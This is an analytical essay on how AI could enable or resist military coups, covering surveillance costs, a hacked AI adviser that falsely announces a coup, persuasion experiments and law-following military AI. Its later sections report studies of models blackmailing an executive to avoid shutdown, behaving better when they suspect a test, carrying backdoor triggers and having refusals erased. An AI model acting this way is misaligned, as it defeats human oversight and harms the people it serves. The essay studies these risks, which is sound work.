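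A small model would miss a lot, so the service might have a better one review the people it flags. Suppose the first model flagged 1% of people each day, and the second read 100,000 tokens of each flagged person's past messages. At $5 per million tokens, the price Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, this would add about $84,000 a day and bring the cost of the whole system to about $32 million a year. The same money would pay for 640 employees at an assumed $50,000 each.

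Human staff could not practically read every citizen's messages. Each citizen's messages would come to 750 words a day, which take three minutes to read at 250 words a minute. One reader could cover 160 people in an eight-hour shift, so the service would need 105,000 readers on duty every day, more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff.

Using the same two-stage system to watch only an army of 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees would cost even less, about $574,000 a year. A general could hide that expense in a procurement budget far more easily than he could hide 22,585 informants.

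These figures leave out the hardest part, getting the messages. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that even the company carrying them can't read them. A government would have to break into phones or make companies weaken the encryption, and both require skilled people who might object. The Stasi's informants also heard conversations in barracks and kitchens, and people planning a coup tend to avoid discussing it in text messages. AI could therefore replace the people who read and sort reports sooner than it could replace the informants who wrote them.

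### What disappears with the analysts

Analysts can refuse an order, leak it to the press or report it to an inspector. Forethought argues that a head of state who replaced government employees with loyal AI systems would remove these checks. Cheap AI labor would also let leaders use legal powers they now lack the staff to use, for example by enforcing minor laws only against their opponents.

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former army captain who had taught at the army's intelligence school, revealed in the *Washington Monthly* that the US Army was spying on civilian politics. Nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators, working from about 300 offices, were tracking protests around the country. More than 100 former agents later told Pyle what they had done, and Senator Sam Ervin held hearings in 1971. The army cut the program back.

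Pyle had not worked on the program, but he learned of it because so many people in the army's intelligence branch had, and one of them told him. If 1,000 investigators each had even a 1% chance of talking, the chance that none would talk was about 1 in 23,000. A similar program run by AI might need ten administrators, and if each had the same 1% chance of talking, the chance that none would talk would be about 90%. The administrators might also see less of the surveillance. An investigator in 1970 knew he was photographing students at a march, but an engineer who keeps the servers running may never look at the data the model processes.

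Refusals to carry out surveillance would also become rarer. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, signed a letter refusing to take part in surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. Their refusal didn't end the surveillance, but the public learned from it what the unit did.

American intelligence employees can also take a complaint to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency who can pass it on to Congress. Inspectors rarely discover abuses without such complaints, because they can't examine everything. With AI, an inspector could in principle have a complete record of every question anyone asked the system, which would be better than an employee's memory. But the record would help only if the inspector could read it without the director's permission and knew to look.

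### An adviser that announces a coup

In most of Forethought's scenarios, plotters use AI to control machines, but in one they use it to mislead human soldiers. The army in that scenario has not fully automated its forces but relies heavily on AI for strategic advice. Several suppliers offer AI systems, and most personnel use the same one because it is the best. Some senior officials, including the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, become convinced that the civilian government will ruin national security. Those officers hack the system so that it tells everyone in the army at the same moment that the coup has broad support and can't be undone. The plotters then occupy key buildings without serious opposition from the rest of the army.

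The game with two colonels gives a way to judge how well this might work. In the version where each can stay in barracks, a colonel defends the government if he puts the chance that the other backs the coup below 23%, and joins the coup if he puts it above 83%. Suppose he starts at 5%, and his AI adviser then reports that the other regiment has joined the coup. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the adviser has to be 5.7 times as likely to make this report when it is true as when it is false to raise his estimate to 23%, and 95 times as likely to raise it to 83%.

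A hacked adviser would make the report regardless of what the other regiment had done. If an adviser that hasn't been hacked is never wrong about this, a colonel who suspects hacking with probability *h* should treat the report as 1/*h* times as likely if it is true as if it is false. He would defend the government if *h* was above about 18%, stay in barracks if it was between 1% and 18%, and join the coup only if it was below about 1%. The attack could therefore keep many officers in barracks but would recruit few of them. Keeping them in barracks might be enough for plotters with their own troops in the capital.

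The attack is stronger than this calculation suggests. If the colonels phone each other, each can truthfully say that his adviser reports a successful coup, and the two reports look like independent confirmation even though they come from one hacked system. Even a colonel who is sure the report is false has to ask whether the other colonel believes it, because he doesn't want to resist alone.

The attack would fail if the colonels shared information that had not come from their advisers. Each could ask the other whether his regiment had joined. A loyal general could go on television, as de Gaulle did in 1961, and officers could compare what they saw on the street with what the adviser told them. Plotters would want to cut those channels first, which takes more people and preparation. An army could also easily weaken the attack by warning officers that the adviser could be hacked, which would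 raise *h*.

If the command software checked signatures, false orders would be harder to spread than false advice, because a hacker without a general's key couldn't forge the general's orders. But a hacker who controlled the general's AI adviser might be able to trick him into giving the order himself. The adviser could tell a loyal general that mutineers were about to storm parliament and persuade him to have his own troops seal it off, and every unit would receive an order with a genuine signature.

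Armies have begun to rely on AI, but mostly for other kinds of work. In its war on Iran, the US military hit more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesize intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike plans, according to *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper predicts that armies will adopt AI agents, which take actions as well as giving advice, over the next few years. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million personnel, beginning with Google's Gemini.

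That satisfies some of Forethought's conditions. Many officers have access to the same tools, and CNAS warns that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. But there is little public evidence that officers would ask a chatbot whether their government had fallen, or believe its answer over a phone call from headquarters. They might come to trust a system that much if it had been right about thousands of targets. Having several suppliers would help only if officers used different ones. In Forethought's scenario, the army has several suppliers and still ends up depending on one.

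### How well AI persuades people

An AI adviser might also argue with officers who doubted it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how well AI would do this. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, run with the UK AI Security Institute between October 2025 and May 2026.

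In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted in writing for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The third experiment used the same test with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

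| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | How much more the AI produced |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could have been chance.

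The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages about as long as theirs and take as long over them. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how far people's opinions moved. Accuracy made little difference, and participants who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied.

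In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on the people who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither were the AI's and the canvassers' effects on donations.

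The fading matters less for a coup than for an election campaign, because a coup may need to influence officers for only one night. But the participants in the experiments were paid volunteers who chatted with strangers about public policy and risked at most a pound. An officer in a coup has far more at stake, and he can ask colleagues he has known for years. The AI also needed long messages and a reader with 14 minutes to spare. A short alert on a colonel's screen would be closer to the slowed version of the AI, which had no advantage over trained humans.

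The finding about false claims is more worrying, because a plotter who can mislead officers about what other units are doing doesn't need to change their politics. People in these experiments were poor at noticing when their partner got facts wrong. But an officer in a coup has a very strong reason to check such claims, which most participants lacked.

### Domestic surveillance in 2025 and 2026

American agencies have used AI mainly on foreigners inside the United States. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs that they supported Hamas. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build a system that would help choose people to deport and track their cases. Agencies can also buy location records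 from data brokers, often without a warrant. There is no public evidence that any of them uses AI to read the whole population's messages.

US rules on AI in national security became looser in June 2026, when a White House memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and the framework published with it. That framework banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum steps for managing risk. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), points out that the new memorandum contains nothing comparable. The memorandum still says that AI must be used consistently with privacy law, but it mentions only the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects other people living in the country. Surveillance was also one of the uses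 of AI that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about earlier in the year.

Chinese police were using software to pick out suspects well before the current generation of AI. In Xinjiang, a region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, phones and officers' reports and flagged people for investigation. Some evidence suggests that officials want to add language models. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of "high-risk" Uyghurs. The proposal is weak evidence that anyone built the system, but it shows that someone thought officials would buy it.

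*The Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit where the reservists had refused to serve in 2014, had trained a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages, so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. The unit was using AI for much the same work as in the cost estimate above, though on a population under military occupation rather than on Israel's own citizens. The reporters relied partly on people who knew the project from the inside, so building such a system still involved people who might talk about it.

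### Predicting who will be disloyal

A service that read every soldier's messages would still have trouble finding plotters, because there are so few of them. Suppose 30 people in an army of 300,000 are planning a coup, and a very good system flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 27 plotters and about 3,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be a plotter.

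A ruler may not mind and could dismiss all 3,000, though he would lose some good officers and give the rest a reason to hate him. Police in Xinjiang did something similar on a larger scale. A leaked bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training".

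A plotter looking for recruits could not tolerate mistakes in the same way. Suppose 100 of an army's 1,000 senior officers would join him. If software found 90 of them but also wrongly picked out 10% of the rest, his list would have 180 names, half of them wrong. If he approached five people on the list, the chance that all five were sympathetic would be about 3%, and anyone who wasn't might report him. Without the list, the chance would be about one in 100,000, so the software would greatly improve his odds but still be too unreliable to use alone. Chun chose his allies from a society whose members had known each other for years.

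If, as Singh argues, officers in a coup mostly side with whoever they expect to win, their choice depends on what they hear that night, so years of their private messages won't reveal it. Software might identify the firmest loyalists and the angriest malcontents, but many officers fall in between, and they often decide the outcome.

### Troops and rival services

Kim Jae-gyu, who killed President Park, ran a much more famous intelligence service than Chun's. According to the official investigation, he asked General Jeong that night to take control of the situation, and Jeong refused. Kim had informants all over the country but commanded no troops, and soldiers arrested him within hours. Chun ran a smaller agency, but his coup succeeded seven weeks after the assassination because his friends commanded regiments.

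Automation might change this if an intelligence service acquired its own armed robots. The Stasi had a guards regiment, and many governments give their security services armed units. A director with a few hundred patrol robots, and AI that tracked everyone's location, would need fewer allies than Chun did. He would still have to deal with the regular army, whose commanders could each find out that the robots were not theirs.

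The same surveillance can also catch the plotter. If reading every officer's messages costs about as much as a few armored vehicles, both a president and a rival agency can afford it. A government is safest when the people who watch the army don't answer to its leaders. East Germany's Main Department I didn't take orders from the army's leaders or have to account to them, so a general planning a coup would have had to deceive a service he didn't control.

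Such a service is dangerous when its own head plots to seize power. Park could use the Defense Security Command against his generals, but after his death nobody was in a position to watch its commander, Chun. South Korea kept the agency, under several names, for another 46 years, until the end of July 2026. In December 2024, its commander had a list of politicians to locate.

Using AI would also leave a record of a plotter's requests. A director who asked his system for the home addresses of every opposition leader, or the names of the officers most likely to resist, would create a log of the plot before carrying it out. He could order his staff to delete the log, but that would give more people a chance to refuse. If he could delete it himself, the log would protect the government only if another agency already had a copy.

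## Military AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some of the officers who slowed the operation in Seoul used the limited freedom that armies give soldiers. A soldier may question an order, and must refuse one that is plainly criminal. Engineers could build a similar limit into the machines that replace soldiers, so that a general's robots would not carry out his order to seize parliament.

### The soldier's duty to refuse

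American soldiers risk a court-martial if they disobey a lawful order. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, an order is presumed lawful, and soldiers disobey it at their own peril. The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can cite the order as a defense in court, unless he knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

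Lieutenant William Calley defended his part in the My Lai massacre by saying his captain had ordered the killing. American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese villagers there in March 1968, according to War on the Rocks' *Military AI*. A court-martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people, and an appeals court held that any ordinary person would have known it was illegal to kill unarmed captives. An Israeli court had set a similar standard in 1958, after border police shot nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work and hadn't heard about a new curfew. The judge wrote that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order.

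A soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders is narrow. When an order is illegal but not obviously so, a soldier who obeys is fairly safe, while one who refuses takes a risk, because a court may later decide that the order was lawful. Most coup orders, such as an order to block a road, are of this kind.

Soldiers in that position have options short of refusal, as the officers in Seoul did. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes responses ranging from questioning an order that doesn't fit what a unit can see, to carrying out a reckless order slowly, to refusing outright.

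No court can punish a robot, so its designers have to decide directly how unlawful an order must be before the robot refuses it. They could copy the soldier's rule or set a stricter one for certain orders. A parked robot can wait all night for confirmation without the career risk that a lieutenant takes by keeping his colonel waiting.

### Law-following AI

The lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Ketan Ramakrishnan and their colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law, and to refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would carry out any order, legal or not.

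Earlier proposals for law-abiding software mostly had programmers translate statutes into code, rule by rule. That can work for a speed limit, but nobody can list in advance every way to obstruct a parliament. O'Keefe and his colleagues point out that language models can already read a law and reason about how it applies to a case. They also want legislators to place legal duties directly on AI agents, as they already do on companies.

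A law-following military system would therefore do more than confirm that the general signed the order and commands these robots. It would work out what the order would do, such as keeping elected members away from the chamber where they vote, and check whether the law forbids this and whether any law the general cites gives him the power to order it. If the order was clearly illegal, the system would refuse it.

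### One order under four designs

Suppose a country's constitution lets the president declare an emergency, lets the legislature end it by majority vote, and forbids anyone to stop the legislature from meeting. The president signs an emergency decree that restricts movement in the capital. At 11 p.m., while members are on their way to vote it down, a general orders 200 autonomous armored vehicles to surround the legislature and let nobody in. He attaches the decree to his order.

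| Design | What the vehicles do | What the general could try next |
|---|---|---|
| Pure obedience | Check his signature and surround the building | He needs nothing more |
| Legal compliance | Refuse, because the constitution protects the meeting | Find a better legal argument or lie about the facts |
| Ban on domestic use of force | Stay in their depot, if the ban is broad enough | Claim that the people outside are foreign troops, or send human soldiers |
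| Referral to a court | Wait for a judge, or move and then stop if the judge objects | Cut the line to the court or get hold of the judge |

Vehicles designed only to obey would follow the general's order with or without the decree. Vehicles designed to follow the law would take the decree into account, but they would still refuse the order because a decree can't override the constitution. Their refusal depends on how clearly the constitution protects the legislature. If it gave the president unlimited emergency powers, the same vehicles would surround the building.

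Forethought suggests the domestic ban more tentatively than legal compliance. Under the ban, fully autonomous weapons could operate abroad, but at home only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. Only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection by citizens. The general's plan to block the legislature's doors with vehicles involves no shooting, so a rule against shooting citizens would allow it, at least until a member tried to get past, while a rule against any operation at home would stop it.

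A ban on all domestic use of autonomous military vehicles is easy to test, because the software has to check only the vehicle's location, not whether an order is constitutional. Someone plotting a coup would again need human soldiers willing to surround the legislature, but the vehicles couldn't be used to defend it against them. The ban works only while the country keeps enough human troops to handle an emergency without robots. If an army replaced most of its infantry with robots, its generals would soon ask for an exception.

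In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the army from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Congress allows it in the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops at home to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law when ordinary means fail. The act leaves the president most of the judgment about when those conditions are met. If the designers of a robot army copied these rules, a president could lift the ban by declaring an insurrection.

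Whether referring an order to a court works depends on what the vehicles do while they wait for a ruling. Forethought mentions a court that could veto unlawful orders, which might mean that an order stands until a judge objects. In Seoul, the Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it. A court ruling the next morning would have come in time only if the vehicles had stayed where they were. Making every order wait for a judge would be absurd in a war, but armies could require it only for orders against a short list of places, such as the legislature, the courts and the main broadcasters.

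### When the law is unclear

Suppose that an old statute lets the president "protect the seat of government" in an emergency, and that no court has ruled on whether this includes closing the legislature. The president's lawyers say it does, but the speaker's lawyers disagree. A law-following system that receives the order at 11 p.m. must still decide what to do. Forethought considers three ways to settle such cases and finds a danger in each.

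The system could try to infer what the author of the law, or of its own behavior rules, intended. People usually want their instructions read this way, but the author might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. If the official who drafted the vehicles' rules privately meant "obey the president in a crisis", the vehicles would surround the building, even though the legislators who approved the rules never agreed to that.

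The system could instead predict how an official committee, such as the country's highest court, would rule. People already defer to courts on what the law means, but only within limits. If a supreme court announced that it would now also run the government, human soldiers would probably ignore it. Machines that always followed the court's reading of the law would obey, so a majority of nine judges could stage a coup by issuing a ruling. Forethought considers a variant in which the system predicts how the judges would rule if they were sane and acting in good faith. This would guard against bribed or threatened judges, but somebody would have to define good faith, and the outcome of cases would then depend on that definition.

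Or the system could rely on its own reading of what the text reasonably means. Nobody outside the system could then change its answer with a phone call, but a lawyer might find an unanticipated loophole. If the constitution forbade anyone to interrupt a session, the general could argue that a session hasn't begun until the members are inside. Designers could train the system to reject unreasonable loopholes, but it would then be making political judgments in a crisis without a vote to authorize them.

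Forethought doesn't choose among the three. It most firmly recommends putting enormous effort into finding strange cases, even absurd ones, before deployment, and keeping the rules that least often fail catastrophically.

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes a case in which an AI's reading of the law conflicts with the official one. A fictional American general, Rennick, orders an autonomous corps to secure the Capitol. He supports the order with a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. In the memo, which arrives through verified channels, the office concludes that the deployment is lawful under the Insurrection Act. The AI finds the reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the act. It doesn't know that the office's new head is an associate of Rennick's. If it obeys,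 it may be helping a coup that the Supreme Court would later call illegal, but if it refuses, it puts its own legal opinion above that of a legitimate human authority.

In such cases, the AI can weigh the harm of wrongly refusing against the harm of wrongly obeying. Suppose it thinks the order is lawful with probability *p*, that wrongly refusing would do harm *R*, and that wrongly obeying would do harm *S*. Refusing does less harm on average whenever *p* is below *S*/(*R* + *S*). If helping a coup is 100 times as bad as leaving the Capitol without robots for one night, the AI should refuse unless it is more than 99% sure that the order is lawful. Rennick's memo might raise its confidence from 20% to 70%, and it would still be right to refuse. With an order to shoot down an incoming missile, wrongly refusing would do far more harm than wrongly obeying, so the AI should obey even if it has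 serious doubts. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a single threshold for all orders would be a mistake.

### Seizing power without breaking the law

An AI that refused only unlawful orders would not stop a plotter whose orders were lawful, even if it always read the law correctly. On 28 February 1933, the day after the German parliament building burned, President Hindenburg invoked his constitutional powers to sign an emergency decree suspending civil liberties. Hitler's government used the decree to arrest Communist deputies and others. On 23 March the remaining deputies met in an opera house, with Nazi paramilitaries around the building and in its corridors, and voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without them. Lawyers still argue about how much of this was legal. An AI guarding the opera house would have had to settle that question, and it could easily have concluded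 that the decree was valid.

Davidson describes a future scenario in which nobody breaks any law. An army has automated its fighting units, but thousands of officers each command a different part of it. Somebody with full legal authority then tells an AI system to connect all the units to one terminal. Anyone who held that terminal, including a thief, could direct the entire force. The order harms nobody immediately, but it removes the protection of needing many officers to cooperate.

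Forethought acknowledges that some dangerous acts may be legal, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty, and recommends separate rules against them. But with each added rule, the system's behavior depends less on the law and more on whoever wrote the rules. Limiting the added rules to a short list approved by the legislature would reduce this problem. The list could forbid, for example, preventing the legislature from meeting or putting a whole army under one person's control.

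### Refusal and human control

Many people who worry about military AI want humans to stay in control of it, and a machine that overrules a general seems to conflict with that goal. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* recommends that the Pentagon extend the human-judgment standard in its directive on autonomous weapons to the newest AI models. If AI-operated vehicles refuse a general's order, the general's judgment no longer decides what they do. An observer might also be unable to tell whether the vehicles had recognized a coup or malfunctioned.

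The War on the Rocks essay about My Lai helps show how much control the general would lose. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed between American soldiers and villagers and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on him or the people he was trying to rescue. In the essay, a drone takes his place. A drone that only carries out its assigned task is a tool. One that can weigh goals and warn the soldiers about civilians is a coach, because they can ignore it. One that threatens to shoot them is an enforcer. A drone could also fall between these roles, for example by reporting the soldiers to headquarters when they ignore its warning.

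A vehicle that refuses to surround a legislature does much less than Thompson did. It doesn't point a weapon at the general or stop him from using other forces. Designers could also treat orders to start and stop differently, so that the vehicles would need a lawful reason to move against the legislature but would always stop when an authorized person told them to. Forethought recommends a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation, mainly to protect against secret loyalties. With such a design, people could always shut the machines down, which is the kind of human control that matters most for accidents.

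This reply weakens as armies automate. A general whose 200 vehicles refuse an order can call a human battalion, but if the whole army is automated, a refusal could leave the country with no armed force, which is a lot of power for software to hold. A plotter who held the off-switch could also turn off the machines defending the legislature, or he might replace the software. Davidson lists submission to retraining as a hard case, because a machine that resisted every change would be dangerous, but one that accepted every change could quickly be retrained to obey a plotter.

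Commanders also have reasons to object to AI that refuses unlawful orders. Torges points out that a commander has good reason to support authentication and protection against hackers, because they keep his force under his control. He often resists checks on his own orders, and anyone who wants to introduce such checks usually needs his agreement. A president who feared his generals might require their AI to refuse unlawful orders, but would have less reason to accept the same check on his own orders.

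It also matters how often the AI would wrongly refuse lawful orders. Suppose an army's AI receives a million orders a year and wrongly refuses one in 1,000. The army would soon remove a feature that failed 1,000 times a year, sometimes in battle. If the legal check applied only to orders aimed at the country's own institutions, it might cover 100 orders a year. Even if it wrongly refused one in 20 of those, officers would have to sort out only five mistakes a year, none under enemy fire. The narrower check would protect against coups almost as well.

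### False facts and enemy tricks

An AI that understood the law perfectly could still be wrong about the facts. In Davidson's scenario, General Rennick tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. The general in the legislature example could say that armed men were about to storm the building and that the vehicles had to keep everyone out, including legislators, for their own safety. He could support the story with faked video. Human soldiers are also easy to deceive, but a battalion contains hundreds of people with phones, and some of them would soon learn that there was no attack.

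One answer is to give the vehicles sources of information that the general doesn't control. For example, the speaker of the legislature could have her own signing key, which would let the vehicles confirm that she hadn't asked for protection and that the members had voted. A plotter would then have to seize her key as well as fake the video.

Another answer is to base the rule on what the vehicles would do, whatever the reason. If they may never keep members out of the legislature, they don't have to determine whether the story about armed men is true. They would also let members walk into a real attack, but that seems acceptable because human guards could still warn the members, who could decide for themselves whether to enter.

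A foreign enemy might exploit refusal too. If its commanders learned that certain sights made the machines stop, they could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks or drive civilians ahead of their tanks. Armies already face this problem, because the laws of war require human soldiers to hold fire in many of the same situations. An enemy might also forge a court ruling so that the machines would treat their orders as illegal. The army could prevent this by requiring court rulings to be signed the same way as generals' orders.

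Narrower grounds for refusal give an enemy less to exploit. An enemy fighting at the border gains nothing from a rule that AI systems must refuse to use force against their own country's legislature. If foreign troops occupied the legislature, human soldiers would have to retake it, or somebody would need the authority to suspend the rule. A plotter would try to obtain that authority, so it would be safer shared among several people than held by a single general.

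### What tests have found

Most weapons that select their own targets today are too simple to refuse an order. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, says in Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armies have used such weapons since the early 1980s. Many follow fixed rules. The Phalanx, a gun that protects ships, shoots at incoming missiles when an operator turns on its automatic mode, and it cannot represent the law or the purpose of an order. Any refusal on legal grounds would have to come from software higher in the chain of command, where armies have begun to use language models.

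Researchers can measure how often those models refuse bad orders. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) compared people and language models directly, using a much milder kind of order. Participants could earn more money by having an agent, either another person or a language model, misreport the results of die rolls. When the instructions were to cheat fully, most human agents didn't comply, but the models usually did. Warnings that forbade the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. These results may not carry over to military AI, because lying about dice is very different from blockading a parliament, and developers have released several generations of models since.

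CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reviews research on whether AI systems pursue the objectives people intend, and explains why good test results may not carry over to real use. In a June 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a simulated company's email. The models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and leading models regularly blackmailed him. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of runs where it stated that it thought the situation was real, but in 7% of runs where it stated that it was probably in a test.

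AI models have become better at noticing tests. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested more than 80% of the time in some evaluations, up from less than 10% for its predecessor. It misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion. AI-operated vehicles that refused every illegal order on a test range might therefore act differently outside a real legislature. A plotter could also try to exploit this by telling them that the operation was only an exercise, as plotters have often told human soldiers.

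CNAS also describes models that researchers trained to behave normally until they encountered a certain trigger. These models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behavior. An army could test its vehicles thousands of times without trying the phrase that would make them obey unlawful orders.

A more ordinary weakness is that a commander can keep rewording an illegal order. If a system refused the order 99% of the time and each new wording had an independent chance of success, a general who tried 20 wordings would have an 18% chance of getting one through. After 100 wordings his chance would be 63%. If every refusal alerted someone outside his command, he might get only one attempt. Forethought recommends alerting independent people when anyone asks an AI system for help with a coup, but CNAS lists "inappropriate whistleblowing attempts" among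 the ways in which military AI could go wrong. An army could reduce that danger by fixing in advance which refusals trigger a report and who receives it, so that the model doesn't contact a journalist on its own initiative.

Whoever has full access to a model can also remove its refusals. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 openly available chat models and found that one pattern in each model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused harmful requests. When they erased that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing and otherwise worked about as well as before. Refusal training can therefore stop a general who can only send the machine orders, but not one whose engineers can alter its software.

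The research that CNAS reviews includes no test of how a fielded military system responds to an unlawful order. CNAS says that researchers have done only limited work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave, and it wants the government to build realistic environments for testing this. It expects misbehavior to be harder to prevent in the armed forces, because developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, while soldiers sometimes have to deceive and kill. In the Cipher Brief article, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency calls for the Pentagon to approve each model for specific jobs instead of declaring it safe in general. By that standard, a model approved for ranking targets would need a separate test before it controlled vehicles in the capital.

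A basic test wouldn't be expensive. If a system refused 300 randomly chosen versions of an order to surround the legislature, testers could be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than one in 100 such versions. But a plotter would choose his wording to get past the refusals, so Forethought wants several independent groups to search for the orders the system is most likely to obey.

### The developers' own rules

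Anthropic addresses seizures of power most directly. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. According to Briefly's *How much control should the US government have over AI*, one of the constitution's aims is to prevent a group of humans from using AI to "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power". Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such a seizure has always needed, and compares it to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. It may act as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist being shut down.

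In the legislature example, this rule would have a model assess whether the general was taking power through a fair process and would remain accountable to courts and voters. The rule covers some cases that legal compliance would miss, such as a coup under a valid decree, but it leaves more to the model's judgment, which makes its behavior harder to predict. OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, tells models to comply with applicable laws, which is closer to what O'Keefe and his colleagues propose.

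These documents may not fully apply to military versions. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its main, generally available models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. When it introduced its Claude Gov models for American national security agencies in June 2025, it said they refused less often when working with classified material. It may just be that they no longer refuse requests because the material is marked secret, and the statement doesn't show that Anthropic removed the rule about seizures of power. But people outside the company and its government customers can't check whether the rule still applies.

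Claude was part of the AI that helped the American armed forces choose targets in Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* reports that it ran inside the Maven system. Salvaggio's *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officers asked Claude for advice on targets hours after President Trump blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use. An army can therefore keep using a model while the government is in a dispute with its developer. But choosing targets in a foreign war isn't a seizure of power, so this doesn't show how Claude would respond to an order against Congress.

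The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 favors models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. A model that refused only unlawful orders would in principle fit that preference, but the Pentagon would want to decide what counts as lawful, the question General Rennick's memo was meant to settle. The strategy, as quoted by CNAS, also accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

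Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, argues that the armed forces need rules of their own, according to a summary of his War on the Rocks essay by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. He calls AI the biggest challenge to American civil-military relations since the atomic bomb, because a country now has to keep its army loyal to the constitutional order and its machines aligned with human aims at the same time. He sees the two problems as similar. Armies and AI systems can both do great harm, need some independence to do their jobs and are hard for outsiders to monitor, and the people in charge judge both largely by how they perform in training.

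Lipsky finds Claude's constitution a poor model for an army because it is mostly about values, whereas the US Constitution gives particular powers to particular offices. An AI-operated vehicle outside the legislature would need to apply rules about offices, such as the rule that the president can't dismiss Congress. Lipsky also thinks that machines can't bear moral or legal responsibility, so officers should make the decisions about force that call for human judgment. This conflicts somewhat with having machines refuse officers' orders, although a machine that sent a doubtful order back to a human would satisfy both concerns.

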